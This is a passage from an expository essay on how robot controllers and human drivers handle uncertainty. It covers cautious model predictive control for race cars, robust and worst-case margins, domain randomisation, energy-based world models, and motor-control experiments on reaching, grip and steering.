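A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed margin and a fixed limit on prediction length, and to make the agent more cautious when uncertainty is high. Those limits should be relaxed when uncertainty is low only after tests on real outcomes, under the policy the agent will use, show that the model is accurate in such cases. This gives up some of the speed that a good distribution would allow, but an ensemble that is wrong but has low uncertainty can then do no more harm than having no ensemble.

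## Can robots do without an explicit distribution?

Uncertainty estimates are hard to get right, so many engineers try to do without them. A robot can correct the errors of a single model as they appear, plan for the worst disturbance within a fixed bound, or learn a policy in thousands of varied simulations. Driving near the limit of grip is a good test of these alternatives, because a small error in modeling the dynamics can make the car spin.

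### Cautious control on a miniature race track

Engineers use the name *model predictive control* for a controller that replans with its model after every action. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, added a Gaussian process to such a controller and raced remote-controlled miniature cars with it. They kept a physical model of the car and let the Gaussian process learn only its errors:

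next state = physical model(state, action) + learned correction + noise.

The correction applies to the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turning, because the car's position follows from these by geometry. The Gaussian process therefore has only five inputs (the three speeds, the motor power and the steering angle), and 325 data points were enough to train it.

The controller adds the mean correction to its prediction and carries the variance forward from step to step, so the predicted position becomes a bell curve that usually widens with time. It then narrows the track accordingly. If r is half the width of the track and σ is the standard deviation of the position in its most uncertain direction, the planned path must stay within

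r − kσ

of the centre line. With r = 20 cm, σ = 4 cm and k = 1, the path may stray 16 cm from the centre instead of 20. Where the model is less certain, σ is larger and the car keeps further from the edge.

The team set k to 1, a weak requirement. In two dimensions, a one-standard-deviation region has only a 39% probability of containing the true position, and raising that to 95% would require k = 2.45. For a single straight edge, the chance of crossing would be up to 16%. The team also narrowed the track for only the first 20 of the 30 predicted steps, to keep the car from driving too cautiously. However, the controller replans every 20 milliseconds, so it can correct most errors long before they reach the size it allows for.

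The car drove 20 laps with the physical model alone and then 20 with the Gaussian process. The average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds and the best from 9.65 to 9.27. With the physical model alone, the car had several small collisions with the edge of the track. Hewing and colleagues describe the later laps as much safer and more consistent, but they don't say how many collisions there were.

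Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, measured the violations in a simulated version of the race. They changed the parameters of the simulated car by up to 15%, added noise and averaged over 200 laps. The violation score is the average squared amount by which the car broke the track limit, in thousandths:

| Controller | Lap time | Violation score |
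|---|---|---|
| Physical model only | 9.55 s | 65.1 |
| Gaussian process | 8.80 s | 0.7 |
| Faster approximation of the Gaussian process | 8.90 s | 1.2 |
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.9 |

The score for the physical model leaves out eight laps in which the car lost the track completely.

Most of the improvement seems to come from better predictions. A controller with the true model, which had no parameter errors to allow for, also had about 96% less violation than the one with the wrong model. The controller with the Gaussian process did better still, perhaps because of its safety margin, but it had also learned to correct a small numerical error that remained in the "true" model. The effects of better predictions and the safety margin are just as hard to separate on the real track. The physical model was poorly tuned, and its controller failed to finish planning within 20 milliseconds about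 a quarter of the time, compared with 0.2% for the controller with the Gaussian process.

### What the spread adds to a better prediction

*Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (Song, 2026) separates the two effects, though only in simulation. Its controller adds its own steering to the driver's to keep the car from spinning. Song measures success by the largest side-slip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. More than 6° counts as a violation, and 15° or more as a spin.

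The controller plans with a simple model in which the sideways force on a tyre keeps growing as the tyre slips more, but on a real tyre that force reaches a maximum. At 21 m/s with the front wheels turned by 4.4°, the simple model predicts that a sedan will turn at 46° per second, but the car can manage only about 16° per second. A controller that aims for 46° per second will push the car past its limit.

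Song trained a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images, to produce samples of the simple model's error for any speed and steering angle. The mean of the samples corrects the turn rate at which the controller aims, and their standard deviation narrows the limits within which it must keep the car. Either part also works alone. The table shows the largest side-slip after a sudden turn of the wheel on a slippery road, in the detailed commercial simulator CarMaker:

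| Version | Sedan | Sports car | SUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 99.5° | 124.8° | 109.5° |
| Narrower limits only | 109.9° | 109.8° | 109.2° |
| Corrected target only | 0.5° | 0.3° | 0.6° |
| Both | 0.5° | 0.3° | 0.6° |

Narrower limits alone didn't help here, because the controller's target was still a turn that the tyres couldn't produce. The corrected target alone prevented every spin and every violation in the 36 combinations of car and test that Song counts. Adding the narrower limits reduced the worst remaining side-slip from 2.95° to 1.33° on a compact car and from 1.47° to 0.67° on the sports car. Song concludes that the mean is enough for safety on these tests and that the spread adds margin. Song's count excludes a violent steering test on a slippery road, in which the sedan and the SUV spun with every version.

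A mean prediction is most likely to be enough in conditions that the training data cover well. Song's model had already trained on the same four cars and nearly all the same manoeuvres. In the race-car test of SBSRL, the car was still learning as it drove, which may be why the version that used only the mean lost more energy in collisions.

Song's model receives the speed and the steering angle but not the friction, and its training data mix dry and slippery roads. Its mean correction is therefore an average over surfaces, weighted by how often each appears in the data, and not the best estimate for one particular road. The designer in effect chooses a prior over surfaces by choosing that mixture.

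The evidence that the spread is calibrated is weaker. Song aimed for a risk of at most 5% and used a simpler simulator to check how often the sedan exceeded its rear-tyre slip limit. The full method never exceeded the limit. But average coverage is again a weak test, because the controller without learning would also have passed, exceeding the limit only 4.9% of the time overall but up to 27% of the time when braking in a turn. Song also found that the margin of 1.645 standard deviations covered 95% of the sampled errors in only about a quarter of operating conditions. Near the limit of grip, the margin would have had to be as large as 3.1 standard deviations.

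Song also replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian process. The SUV then spun on the slippery road in CarMaker, reaching a side-slip of 113°. The controller uses only a mean and a standard deviation from either model, so the Gaussian process must have estimated these less well. Song attributes this to its smoothing out the sharp change where tyres reach their limit. The Gaussian process also had less data, since Song fitted it to each car separately but trained the diffusion model on all four. In the simpler simulator, giving the Gaussian process the data from all four cars closed about half of the gap on the compact car.

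### Margins that grow too fast

Carrying uncertainty forward one step at a time can make a controller far too cautious. In *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control*, Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri (2026) instead train one Gaussian process to predict the error after one step, another to predict the error after two, and so on.

In a simulation of an upright pendulum whose length is known only to within 10%, the usual approach overstated the standard deviation of the angle by a factor of about 15 on average over eight steps. The separate models overstated it by 6%, and their 95% bands contained 95.9% of the outcomes.

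An error of that size can make a controller reject every plan. Suppose a car's position after eight steps has a true standard deviation of 2 cm. A margin of two standard deviations is 4 cm, but a controller that overstates the standard deviation by a factor of 15 would reserve 60 cm. If the car has only 50 cm of room, the controller would judge every plan unsafe.

The separate models need more data. Each takes the whole planned sequence of actions as its input, and nobody can sample every possible sequence. For a simulated lane change, Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri therefore generated steering sequences only from smooth paths between lanes. Their error bands may not hold for a sudden swerve. On the pendulum, they ran 20 trials from each starting point because a single trial gave bands that were too narrow.

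The margin and the plan also depend on each other, so the controller alternates between the two until they settle. Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri argue that they must settle because the margin changes by only a limited amount each time, which keeps the previous plan acceptable. That doesn't follow in general, since even a small change can rule out a plan that runs right up to the limit.

### One model and constant correction

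The best-known case for a single learned model comes from a full-size car. In *Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving*, Spielberg and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to predict how a car moves and used it to steer an experimental vehicle close to the limit of grip. The network made its predictions from the car's present and recent states and control inputs, and kept no distribution over the dynamics.

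The controller follows a path planned in advance and has two parts. The *feedforward* part applies the steering that the model predicts will keep the car on the path. The *feedback* part measures how far the car is from the path and steers it back. On the real car, the neural network performed better than a physics-based model in the same controller.

A controller that uses feedback only needs a roughly accurate model. If a car's steering is 20% less effective than the model predicts, the car starts to run wide, and the controller measures the deviation and steers more. The controller can make this correction without an estimate of how probable a 20% error was.

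But feedback can correct a car only while its tyres have grip to spare. The sideways force needed in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 95% of the highest possible speed uses 90% of its grip and has 10% left for corrections. At 100%, steering more has no effect. A planner therefore has to leave a safety margin in the planned speed before the controller takes over. The right margin depends on how wrong the estimate of grip might be, which neither the feedforward nor the feedback part of the controller can determine.

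Spielberg and colleagues also trained the network on a mixture of data from dry roads and snow. It then made suitable predictions for whichever surface the car was on, without a separate estimate of friction, because the car's recent response to its controls shows how slippery the road is. This works only if that response would have been different on another surface. A car that has been cruising along a straight will have almost the same history on ice as on a dry road, so a network that returns one prediction must compromise between the two when the car reaches a bend.

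Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, protect a single model in another way. They fit the model to data from previous laps of a small race car and store everything the car did on each lap. The stored states form a *safe set*. If each plan ends in a state from which the car has already completed a lap, the controller has at least one way to continue. The car can then try to go faster between these states, and its lap time should never increase from one lap to the next. This method needs no probabilities, but it assumes that what worked before will work again. After rain, a speed that once let the car make the next bend may be too high.

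### Planning for every disturbance within a bound

*Robust* predictive control replaces the probabilities with a set of possible disturbances. The designer states how large a disturbance can be, and the controller accepts a plan only if the robot would stay within its limits under every disturbance of that size or smaller. *Robust Model Predictive Control of Constrained Linear Systems with Bounded Disturbances*, by Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), presents a widely used version, in which the controller plans one path and surrounds it with a tube that contains every path the robot might take.

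Suppose a car has 1 m of room on each side of its planned line. At each step, a disturbance w can push it sideways by up to 5 cm, and feedback removes 20% of its present deviation e. Then

next e = 0.8e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05 m.

The deviation cannot exceed 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 m, because at that distance feedback removes as much as the largest push adds. The controller therefore moves the limits in by 0.25 m and plans within the remaining 0.75 m. Without feedback, the pushes could add up to 1.5 m over 30 steps, and no plan would be acceptable.

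The guarantee is stronger than that of a chance constraint. If the disturbance stays within its bound and the controller finds an acceptable plan at the start, the robot will not break its limits on any run. With a suitable condition on where each plan ends, the controller will also keep finding acceptable plans.

Planning for the worst case makes the car more cautious. If every push between 5 cm left and 5 cm right were equally likely and independent of the last, the deviation would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 cm, and a margin of 8 cm would be enough for 95% confidence at any given step. The worst-case margin of 25 cm is about three times as wide. But errors in a model are rarely independent. A side wind or a wrong estimate of grip pushes the car the same way at every step, and the deviation then approaches 25 cm. Some engineers therefore prefer sets, which require neither a probability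 for each disturbance nor an assumption about how disturbances relate to one another. Song takes a similar precaution within a probabilistic controller by assuming that the model's error stays the same throughout the planned period.

Song nevertheless argues against worst-case margins at the limit of grip, because a set that covers every tyre, load and road surface leaves the controller too little room. In a test of a simulated sedan on dry roads, a constant margin sized for the errors of all four cars led to a median peak side-slip of 3.03°, worse than the 2.48° with no learned margin. Song's full method reached 0.83°. Song takes this as evidence that the benefit comes from fitting the margin to the conditions. However, the full method also corrected the target turn rate, unlike the constant margin, and this correction could explain much of the difference. The constant margin also lacked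 the tube and the guarantee of true robust control.

A harder problem is choosing the bound. In the example of the car approaching a bend, a driver who allows for grip as low as 0.2 can go at 9.9 m/s. Allowing for 0.1 would lower this to 7.0 m/s, and allowing for 0.05 would lower it to 5.0 m/s. The method doesn't determine which bound to use, and a designer who chooses 0.2 has judged that anything lower is too improbable to matter.

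A bound taken from data is still a statement about probability. For example, the largest of 99 recorded errors is a 99% conformal margin, although the controller treats it as certain. Bounds are easier to defend when they come from physics or a component's specification, such as the maximum speed at which a motor can turn the wheels.

### Training in many simulated worlds

With *domain randomisation*, the designer trains a policy in a simulator and varies physical properties such as the robot's mass, ground friction and motor strength from one episode to the next. A policy without memory has to learn one way of behaving that works reasonably well in every version of the simulator.

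Suppose that, on the same bend, each metre per second adds one unit to the score and a collision subtracts 100. A policy without memory does best by always driving at 12.5 m/s, for an average score of 10.5. A policy with memory can tap the brakes first, then drive at 19.8 m/s if the wheels gripped and 9.9 m/s if they slipped, for an average of 17.5. In this *rapid adaptation*, the network's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour changes with what has just happened.

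*RAPTOR*, by Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), is a recent example with real robots. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate policy to fly each one. They then trained a single network with memory to imitate all 1,000 policies. The network has only 2,084 parameters, yet it flew ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 g and 2.4 kg and had different motors, frames and propellers. It adapted to each one within milliseconds, without further training.

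A robot can also combine adaptation with an explicit distribution. Song describes a system by Djeumou and colleagues (2025) in which a diffusion model uses recent measurements to generate samples of a car's tyre and dynamics parameters. A predictive controller plans with these samples, and several cars have used the system to drift on different tyres and surfaces.

The designer must still decide what to vary and how widely. Zhang, Hoffman and Boedecker (2024), in *UDUC*, object that this takes expert knowledge and many simulated environments. They train an ensemble of networks in only one environment and create variety artificially, with a training loss that penalises each network for predicting what the others predict. They warn that without such a loss, the networks can converge on similar predictions and fail when the dynamics change.

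Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by altering simulated robots after training. For example, a walker that had learned with thighs 0.225 m long had to walk with thighs 0.1 to 0.7 m long, and in other tests the friction fell from 0.7 to as little as 0.01. They report consistent improvements. But data from one environment contain little information about how robots and floors differ elsewhere, so the disagreement they create may not resemble the real variation. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their loss amounts to preparing for the worst dynamics within a certain distance of the training environment. The designer still has to choose that bound through one of the loss's settings, and a greater distance can reduce performance in the original environment.

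### Bayesian inference without a stored posterior

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019) argues that a network with memory, trained across many worlds, comes to approximate Bayesian inference even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

Suppose a simulator generates 1,000 roads, of which 100 are icy. The wheels slip on 90 of the icy roads and on 45 of the dry ones. A network sees only whether the wheels slipped and must give a probability q that there is ice. Its penalty on each road is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The 135 roads with a slip all look the same to the network, so it has to give the same q for all of them, and its total penalty there is

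−90 log q − 45 log(1 − q).

This is smallest at q = 90/135, or two thirds, the answer Bayes' rule gave for the same test. In general, the best prediction training can produce is the one an agent with a full posterior would make if its prior were the frequency of each version of the dynamics in the simulator.

The argument also applies to actions. A policy that earns the highest possible average reward across the simulated worlds must act as well as an ideal Bayesian agent would after the same history. It will tap the brakes to test the grip if doing so raises its expected reward. Training can therefore approximate a solution to the Bayes-adaptive decision process even if the policy stores no probabilities. In the bend example, the policy only has to remember whether the wheels slipped.

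Mikulik and colleagues (2020) tested the claim in *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* by training recurrent networks on prediction problems and simple gambling problems with known ideal Bayesian solutions. The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents, and the researchers could also match the networks' internal states to those of the ideal agents. Robots have to solve much harder problems, which usually have no exact solution to compare with. A robot's network may also have too little memory or training to come close to the ideal.

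Even a perfectly trained policy depends on the mix of roads in its simulator. If half of the simulated roads had been icy instead of a tenth, the probability of ice after the wheels grip would be 10% instead of 1%. With a collision cost of 100, the policy would then take the bend at 12.5 m/s instead of 19.8. And if the simulator contained only dry and icy roads, the policy would fail to account for wet ones, just like the driver who considered only those two cases.

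An explicit distribution makes such mistakes easier to find because an engineer can test its calibration, whereas a trained policy may output only an action. The penalties used in training also fix the level of risk the policy accepts, so an engineer who wants to lower it from 5% to 1% may have to retrain the policy. A controller with four weighted cases only has to recalculate its speed.

### Energies in place of probabilities

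Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to probabilities for a different reason. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposes that a world model should give each possible future an *energy*, a number that is low if the future is compatible with the present and high if it isn't. For a present x and a future y, the energy is

F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z),

where z is a latent variable that stands for whatever the present doesn't determine. If a car may skid left or right, one value of z gives the left skid and another the right. Both can have low energy while the midpoint between them has a high one.

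Energies can be turned into probabilities with the formula

p(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−βF(x, y′)) dy′,

where β is a positive constant. The integral runs over every possible future, which makes it intractable if y is, for example, a video. LeCun would therefore do without it. A model that has only to compare futures doesn't need the integral, because it is the same for all of them.

This dispute is about how to represent uncertainty, since LeCun accepts that the world is only partly predictable and that a world model must allow for several futures, which is the purpose of the latent variable. Under his proposal, however, one can no longer read a risk directly from the model.

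In the bend example, the four cases have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 1, energies of 0, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.6 give these probabilities, apart from rounding. Doubling all the energies keeps their order, but the formula then gives ice a probability of 1.2% instead of 10%. With a tolerated risk of 5%, the driver would take the bend at 19.8 m/s instead of 12.5 m/s. A model trained only to give plausible futures lower energies than implausible ones could learn either set of energies.

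A designer could fix the scale by calibrating it against real outcomes. The integral is easy to calculate for a few quantities that matter for safety, such as grip and distance, even if it is intractable for every pixel of a video. Alternatively, the robot could plan for the worst future whose energy is below some threshold. A threshold of 3 would include every case except ice with the near obstacle and would give a speed of 12.5 m/s, but the designer would have to justify the threshold, as with any worst-case bound.

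## Do human drivers represent how unsure they are?

LeCun has cited human drivers as an example of how much a good world model can do. Drivers are sometimes cautious, but a person can be cautious without estimating their own ignorance, for example by always leaving a wide gap to the car ahead. To show that people represent uncertainty, an experimenter has to change how reliable people's knowledge is without changing their best guess, then see whether they act differently. Laboratory studies of arm and hand movements have come closest to doing this.

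### Reaching and gripping

In *Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004), people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor showed where the hand was, but the computer shifted it sideways by a different distance on every reach. The shifts followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through a reach, people usually saw the cursor briefly, either sharp or blurred, and then had to correct for the shift.

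By Bayes' rule, someone who combines the glimpse with past experience should estimate the shift as

estimate = w × (shift seen) + (1 − w) × 1 cm, with w = 0.5² / (0.5² + σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the glimpse. If the cursor appears to be 2 cm off, the estimate should be 1.8 cm when σ is 0.25 cm and 1.2 cm when σ is 1 cm. Without a glimpse it should be 1 cm. The participants followed this pattern: the blurrier the glimpse, the closer their correction came to the average shift. They saw where the cursor landed only after a sharp glimpse, so they couldn't have learned a separate rule for each level of blur by trial and error.

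In this task, uncertainty affects how people form their best estimate, and they then act on that estimate. Grip experiments test whether people also add a margin. Hadjiosif and Smith (2015), in *Flexible Control of Safety Margins for Action Based on Environmental Variability*, had people hold an object while a robot arm varied the load on it. Anyone who holds an object grips it harder than the load strictly requires, and researchers had generally assumed that the extra force was a fixed safety factor, like an engineer's. But grip force turned out to be about three times as sensitive to the standard deviation of the load as to its mean. People gripped roughly hard enough for

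expected load + 3 × standard deviation of the load.

If loads followed a bell curve, the object would slip about once in 740 movements.

The rule predicts that a sudden drop in load can make people tighten their grip. Suppose the load has averaged 4 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the grip is enough for 5.5. The load then drops to 2 newtons. The person's estimate of the mean falls to 3, say, but the surprise raises their estimate of the standard deviation to 1, so they tighten their grip enough for 6 newtons. Hadjiosif and Smith found this pattern in their data, and also found that people tighten their grip after an increase in load much faster than they relax it after a decrease. A fixed safety factor predicts neither effect. These findings are the best evidence here that people keep track of variability and use it to set a margin, although they concern the variability of a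 load that people have already felt many times.

*Learning to Move Amid Uncertainty* (Scheidt, Dingwell and Mussa-Ivaldi, 2001), by contrast, seems to suggest that people constantly correct a point estimate rather than represent how unsure they are. Twelve people reached for targets while a robot pushed their hand sideways with a strength that varied at random from one reach to the next. They learned to compensate for roughly the average push, whatever the shape of the distribution, by adjusting to their errors on the last few reaches. A model that used only the previous reach predicted their behaviour well.

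However, a person who knew the whole distribution would have done much the same. If the penalty for a reach is the square of the error, the best strategy is to prepare for the mean push, as in the classical certainty-equivalence problem. The two experiments are compatible because the penalty for grip errors is lopsided, which makes variability matter. Squeezing slightly too hard wastes a little effort, while squeezing slightly too softly drops the object.

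People also respond to unpredictability in a way that resembles worst-case control. In *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements*, Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff (2019) found that a single unexpected push changed the reaches that followed. People moved faster, corrected disturbances more forcefully and tensed opposing muscles together, which made the arm stiffer against pushes from any direction. They did this without an accurate model of the disturbance. Such a response needs some sense that the world has become unpredictable, but not a probability for each possible push. It also differs from caution in Brainard's sense, because people acted more vigorously when they knew less.

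### Steering between grass and water

These movements last about a second, while a driver steers continuously. In *The Tuning of Human Motor Response to Risk in a Dynamic Environment* (Dunning, Ghoreyshi and colleagues, 2015), twelve people steered a car along a winding two-lane road by tilting a tablet computer. The car slowed to half speed on the centre line and almost stopped if it touched the grass at the edge. Faster runs earned more points, up to 100 each, which were worth money. On some runs, water replaced the grass on one or both sides, and driving into it lost the driver 500 points. The program also shook the car sideways at random 30 times a second, by an amount that differed between runs.

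The drivers kept to the middle of a lane when there was little shaking and moved towards the centre line as it increased, giving up some speed to lower their chance of leaving the road. Their average distance from the centre was 38% smaller with water on both sides than with grass on both sides. When there was water on only one side, they spent 96% of the time in the lane farther from it without shaking, and 89% at the strongest level of shaking used in that condition. Only one participant ever drove into the water, so the others can't have learned to avoid it by driving in.

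This shows that people adjust to both the size of a penalty and the noise in their own movements. It is harder to tell whether they combine the two as an agent with a distribution would. If a car's position has a standard deviation of σ, a driver who accepts a 5% chance of crossing the edge should stay 1.6σ away from it, and one who accepts only 1% should stay 2.3σ away. The difference, 0.7σ, grows with the noise. But Dunning and colleagues report that the larger penalty had the same effect at every noise level they compared. A driver who kept a fixed extra distance from water would produce that result. However, the participants' own unsteadiness also adds to σ, so the expected growth may have been too small to detect.

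### Twelve swerves at 65 km/h

In an experiment by Keen, people drove a real car through the elk test 12 times at a constant 18 m/s (65 km/h). The test is a sharp swerve of the kind a driver might make to avoid an animal. Some drivers began with gentle steering and turned the wheel further as they gained experience. Others made large, variable movements on the first runs and then settled into a pattern.

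Fieldhouse, Keen and Cole (2024) proposed an explanation in *Measurement and Modelling of Driver Learning of Steering Control During Successive Obstacle Avoidance Manoeuvres*. Their simulated driver learns how the car responds by fitting a Gaussian process to past experience. It then plans its steering to minimise

cost = path error + steering effort + λ × variance of the prediction.

The method builds on the cautious controller for miniature race cars, but here the variance adds to the cost instead of narrowing the track. Changing one parameter, λ, reproduces both the cautious and the adventurous style. With a large λ, the simulated driver avoids movements whose results it can't predict, so it steers gently until it has learned more, while with a small λ it steers hard from the start.

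In 2025, Fieldhouse and Cole, in *Uncertainty-Aware Modeling of Learned Human Driver Steering Behaviors on High-Difficulty Maneuvers*, replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a distribution over its weights. They simulated a series of 12 runs 100 times with each model. Each series started with 150 data points, and each run added 70. With a small λ, the neural network did not reliably keep control of the car until about the fourth run, when it had 360 data points. The Gaussian process controlled the car earlier and, on average, with less steering effort. Fieldhouse and Cole attribute the lower effort to its kernel, which assumes that the car responds smoothly. With more data, the neural network has the advantage because its predictions keep improving, while the exact Gaussian process becomes too slow to use.

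The early failures help us understand learning from little data, but they don't show that brains work like Gaussian processes. Real drivers bring years of experience from other cars, and 150 random data points are an arbitrary substitute for that experience.

### Would a simpler driver fit as well?

A model that reproduces cautious steering does not show that cautious drivers compute a variance. Consider a simulated driver who has tried only one steering angle, a₀, and observed the result without noise. With the usual smooth kernel, the Gaussian process's variance at another angle a is

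s² (1 − exp(−(a − a₀)² / ℓ²)) ≈ s² (a − a₀)² / ℓ² for small differences,

where s² is the variance before any data and ℓ is the distance over which the car's response changes. So for small changes, the penalty on variance is just a penalty on the squared difference from what the driver did before. A driver who kept one best guess, and disliked steering very differently from last time, would behave in the same way. That driver would also steer harder with practice, as each run made slightly larger movements familiar.

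The Gaussian process also differs from people in how it responds to surprises. Its variance depends on which actions the driver has tried. The outcomes of those actions affect the variance only through the kernel's settings, which are refitted in each round of training. If the car suddenly slid on the sixth run, the simulated driver's prediction would change, but its variance might not increase. The people in Hadjiosif and Smith's experiment became more careful after a surprise.

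The adventurous drivers are even weaker evidence. If λ is close to zero, the variance hardly affects the plan, and the simulated driver is in effect a point-estimate learner. Fieldhouse and Cole describe the adventurous style as exploratory, but their cost function doesn't reward learning. The large early movements come from planning with a poor model, and any information the driver gains from them is a by-product. In dual control terms, their driver model can represent caution but not probing, which is acting in order to learn.

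One could separate these explanations by having two groups practise in cars with the same average response, which is identical on every run for one group and varies between runs for the other. After the same number of runs, and with the same best guess of the response, drivers who represent uncertainty should steer more gently in the variable car, while drivers guided only by habit should not.

### When the car changes without warning

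In *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, Holly Russell (2015) tested how drivers adapt when their knowledge of a car becomes wrong. She used an experimental car at Stanford University whose computer could change how it handled. Each driver made four lane changes with normal handling, ten with altered handling and six more with normal handling, all at 8 m/s.

In one study, ten drivers had to cope with steering that suddenly became more than seven times as sensitive, so that turning the wheel 12° had the effect that 90° had before. On the first run they made many more corrections and faster movements, but by the tenth run their driving no longer differed significantly from normal. When the normal steering came back, they reached the peak of their steering movement too late. This aftereffect suggests that they had changed their predictions of how the car would respond,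 rather than only reacting to errors. But the other three measures returned to normal at once, so the drivers had evidently not forgotten how the car normally responded. They may have kept more than one version of the dynamics, but the study doesn't show that they gave each version a probability.

In another study, Russell simulated ice for fourteen drivers by cutting the car's effective grip from 0.9 to 0.15. She told them beforehand that the handling would change, but not how. A driver who acted on uncertainty would presumably have begun with a gentler turn. Five drivers did steer gently, but they had done so before they knew of any change, and they hardly used enough grip to notice the ice. The other nine, who normally steered harder, steered faster than usual on the first icy run. Some then tried to change lanes as briskly as usual by steering even faster and further, which is the wrong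 response when the tyres are already sliding. Over ten runs their steering speed returned to normal, although the car's motion stayed less smooth than before.

So caution here mostly reflected personal style. It protected the five gentle drivers as a fixed margin would, but it also kept them from learning about the ice. The others had little reason to be careful, since cruise control held the car at a low speed and a mistake would only knock over a cone. They also couldn't slow down, which is the first thing a worried driver does.

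### Knowing when to look

A driver can use uncertainty to decide when to get more information. *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* (Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 40 people who followed another car along a disused runway and in virtual reality. A screen blocked their view of the car ahead. They could press a button to clear it for 0.3 seconds, but had to do so as few times as they could.

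In the team's model, the simulated driver holds 512 weighted guesses about the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. While the view is blocked, the guesses spread out because the car ahead might brake or accelerate. A standard car-following rule turns each guess into a desired acceleration. The driver applies the mean of these accelerations and looks when their standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

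This driver considers how unsure it is about what to do, which differs from how unsure it is about the world. In the car-following rule, braking grows with the square of the desired gap divided by the actual gap. At the same speeds, misjudging the distance by 2 m changes the desired braking about 27 times as much at a gap of 20 m as at 60 m. The driver therefore does not need to know the exact distance to be safe when the car ahead is far away. But it chooses how hard to brake as a certainty-equivalent agent would.

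Drivers who left longer gaps also went longer without looking, with a correlation of 0.76 on the runway and 0.73 in virtual reality. The model reproduced this relationship although nobody had built it in. But Pekkanen and colleagues had previously proposed a much simpler description, in which a driver looks away for about one second less than the time gap to the car ahead. They still consider it a reasonable approximation, and a driver could follow that rule by judging time, without representing uncertainty.

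The model also predicted variation within individual drivers less well. On the runway, its simulated drivers tended to look away longer when their own gap was longer, with a typical correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.15 for the real drivers. The team suggests that the lead car's mild changes of speed may explain part of the weak correlation, but the simulated drivers followed a similarly mild lead car and still showed a strong correlation. A better test would keep the gap the same and make the car ahead less predictable. If uncertainty controls glances, drivers should look at that car more often.

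Engström, Wei and colleagues (2024) give uncertainty a larger role in *Resolving Uncertainty on the Fly*. Their model belongs to *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the plan with the best value of

match between expected outcomes and preferred ones + information the plan is expected to bring.

The second term rewards the driver for learning, unlike the variance penalty in Fieldhouse and Cole's model. In simulations of passing an object that might hide something on the road, and of dividing attention between the road and another task, the driver traded progress against caution in ways that resemble human behaviour. This shows that one principle can produce such behaviour, but a driver who had learned from experience to slow down near parked vans would behave much the same way.

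Other models represent uncertainty as a *risk field* spread over the road ahead. The field stands for the driver's belief about where the car might end up, and is highest near the car. It lengthens with speed and widens as the driver turns the wheel. The model multiplies the field at each point by how bad it would be to hit whatever is there, then adds up the results to get a perceived risk, which the driver tries to keep below a personal threshold. Like real drivers, a simulated driver slows down for tight bends, narrow lanes and parked cars, and moves away from oncoming traffic. But the field's shape depends only on speed and steering, so it is the same on ice as on a dry road, and the same on a driver's first trip in an unfamiliar car as on the hundredth. The field works like a safety margin that grows with speed, and the model's match to real driving is little evidence about whether drivers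 represent how unsure they are.

### Steering without probabilities

Many successful models of steering contain no uncertainty at all. Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, assume that a driver watches one point on the road nearby and another further ahead. At each moment,

change in steering = k₁ × change in the far point's direction + k₂ × change in the near point's direction + k₃ × near point's direction × time step.

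The model uses the far point to steer smoothly round a bend and the near point to stay in the lane. With three constants and two visible angles, it can follow a curve, recover from a disturbance and change lanes without predicting how the car will respond.

Simple driver models also work on slippery surfaces. *Using Driver Control Models to Understand and Evaluate Behavioral Validity* (Markkula, Romano and colleagues, 2018) fitted two of them to eight professional test drivers, who drove on snow and ice in northern Sweden and then in a simulator. In one task, the drivers approached at about 45 km/h and moved 12 m sideways within 30 m, across a strip of polished ice. The paper argues that models for comparing a simulator with a real car can usually leave out details of the senses and muscles, and it found one of its two models clearly preferable.

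That argument doesn't concern uncertainty, and the drivers had little to be uncertain about. Half of them had at least 15 winters of experience in such tests, and all repeated the manoeuvres. Certainty equivalence works well when estimates of the grip are that good. In the lane change, Markkula and colleagues also let drivers who failed enter more slowly on the next attempt. Not knowing the grip matters most when a driver chooses that speed, as in the bend example, and a model of steering doesn't include that choice.

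Some psychologists doubt that drivers weigh risks even when they choose a speed. The *zero-risk theory* of Näätänen and Summala, which Pekkanen and colleagues discuss, holds that drivers usually keep familiar safety margins, such as a certain gap or distance from the kerb, and become aware of risk only when they can't. On this view most everyday caution is habit. The habit may reflect a good deal of past experience of what goes wrong, as an engineer's safety factor does, but the driver no longer has to think about it.

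### How well do drivers judge themselves?

Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, found that 93% of his American participants and 69% of his Swedish ones placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers. Drivers who could consult well-calibrated uncertainty should be able to say how well they are driving, but comparisons with other drivers are a poor test of that uncertainty because people overrate themselves at many things and rarely know how well others drive.

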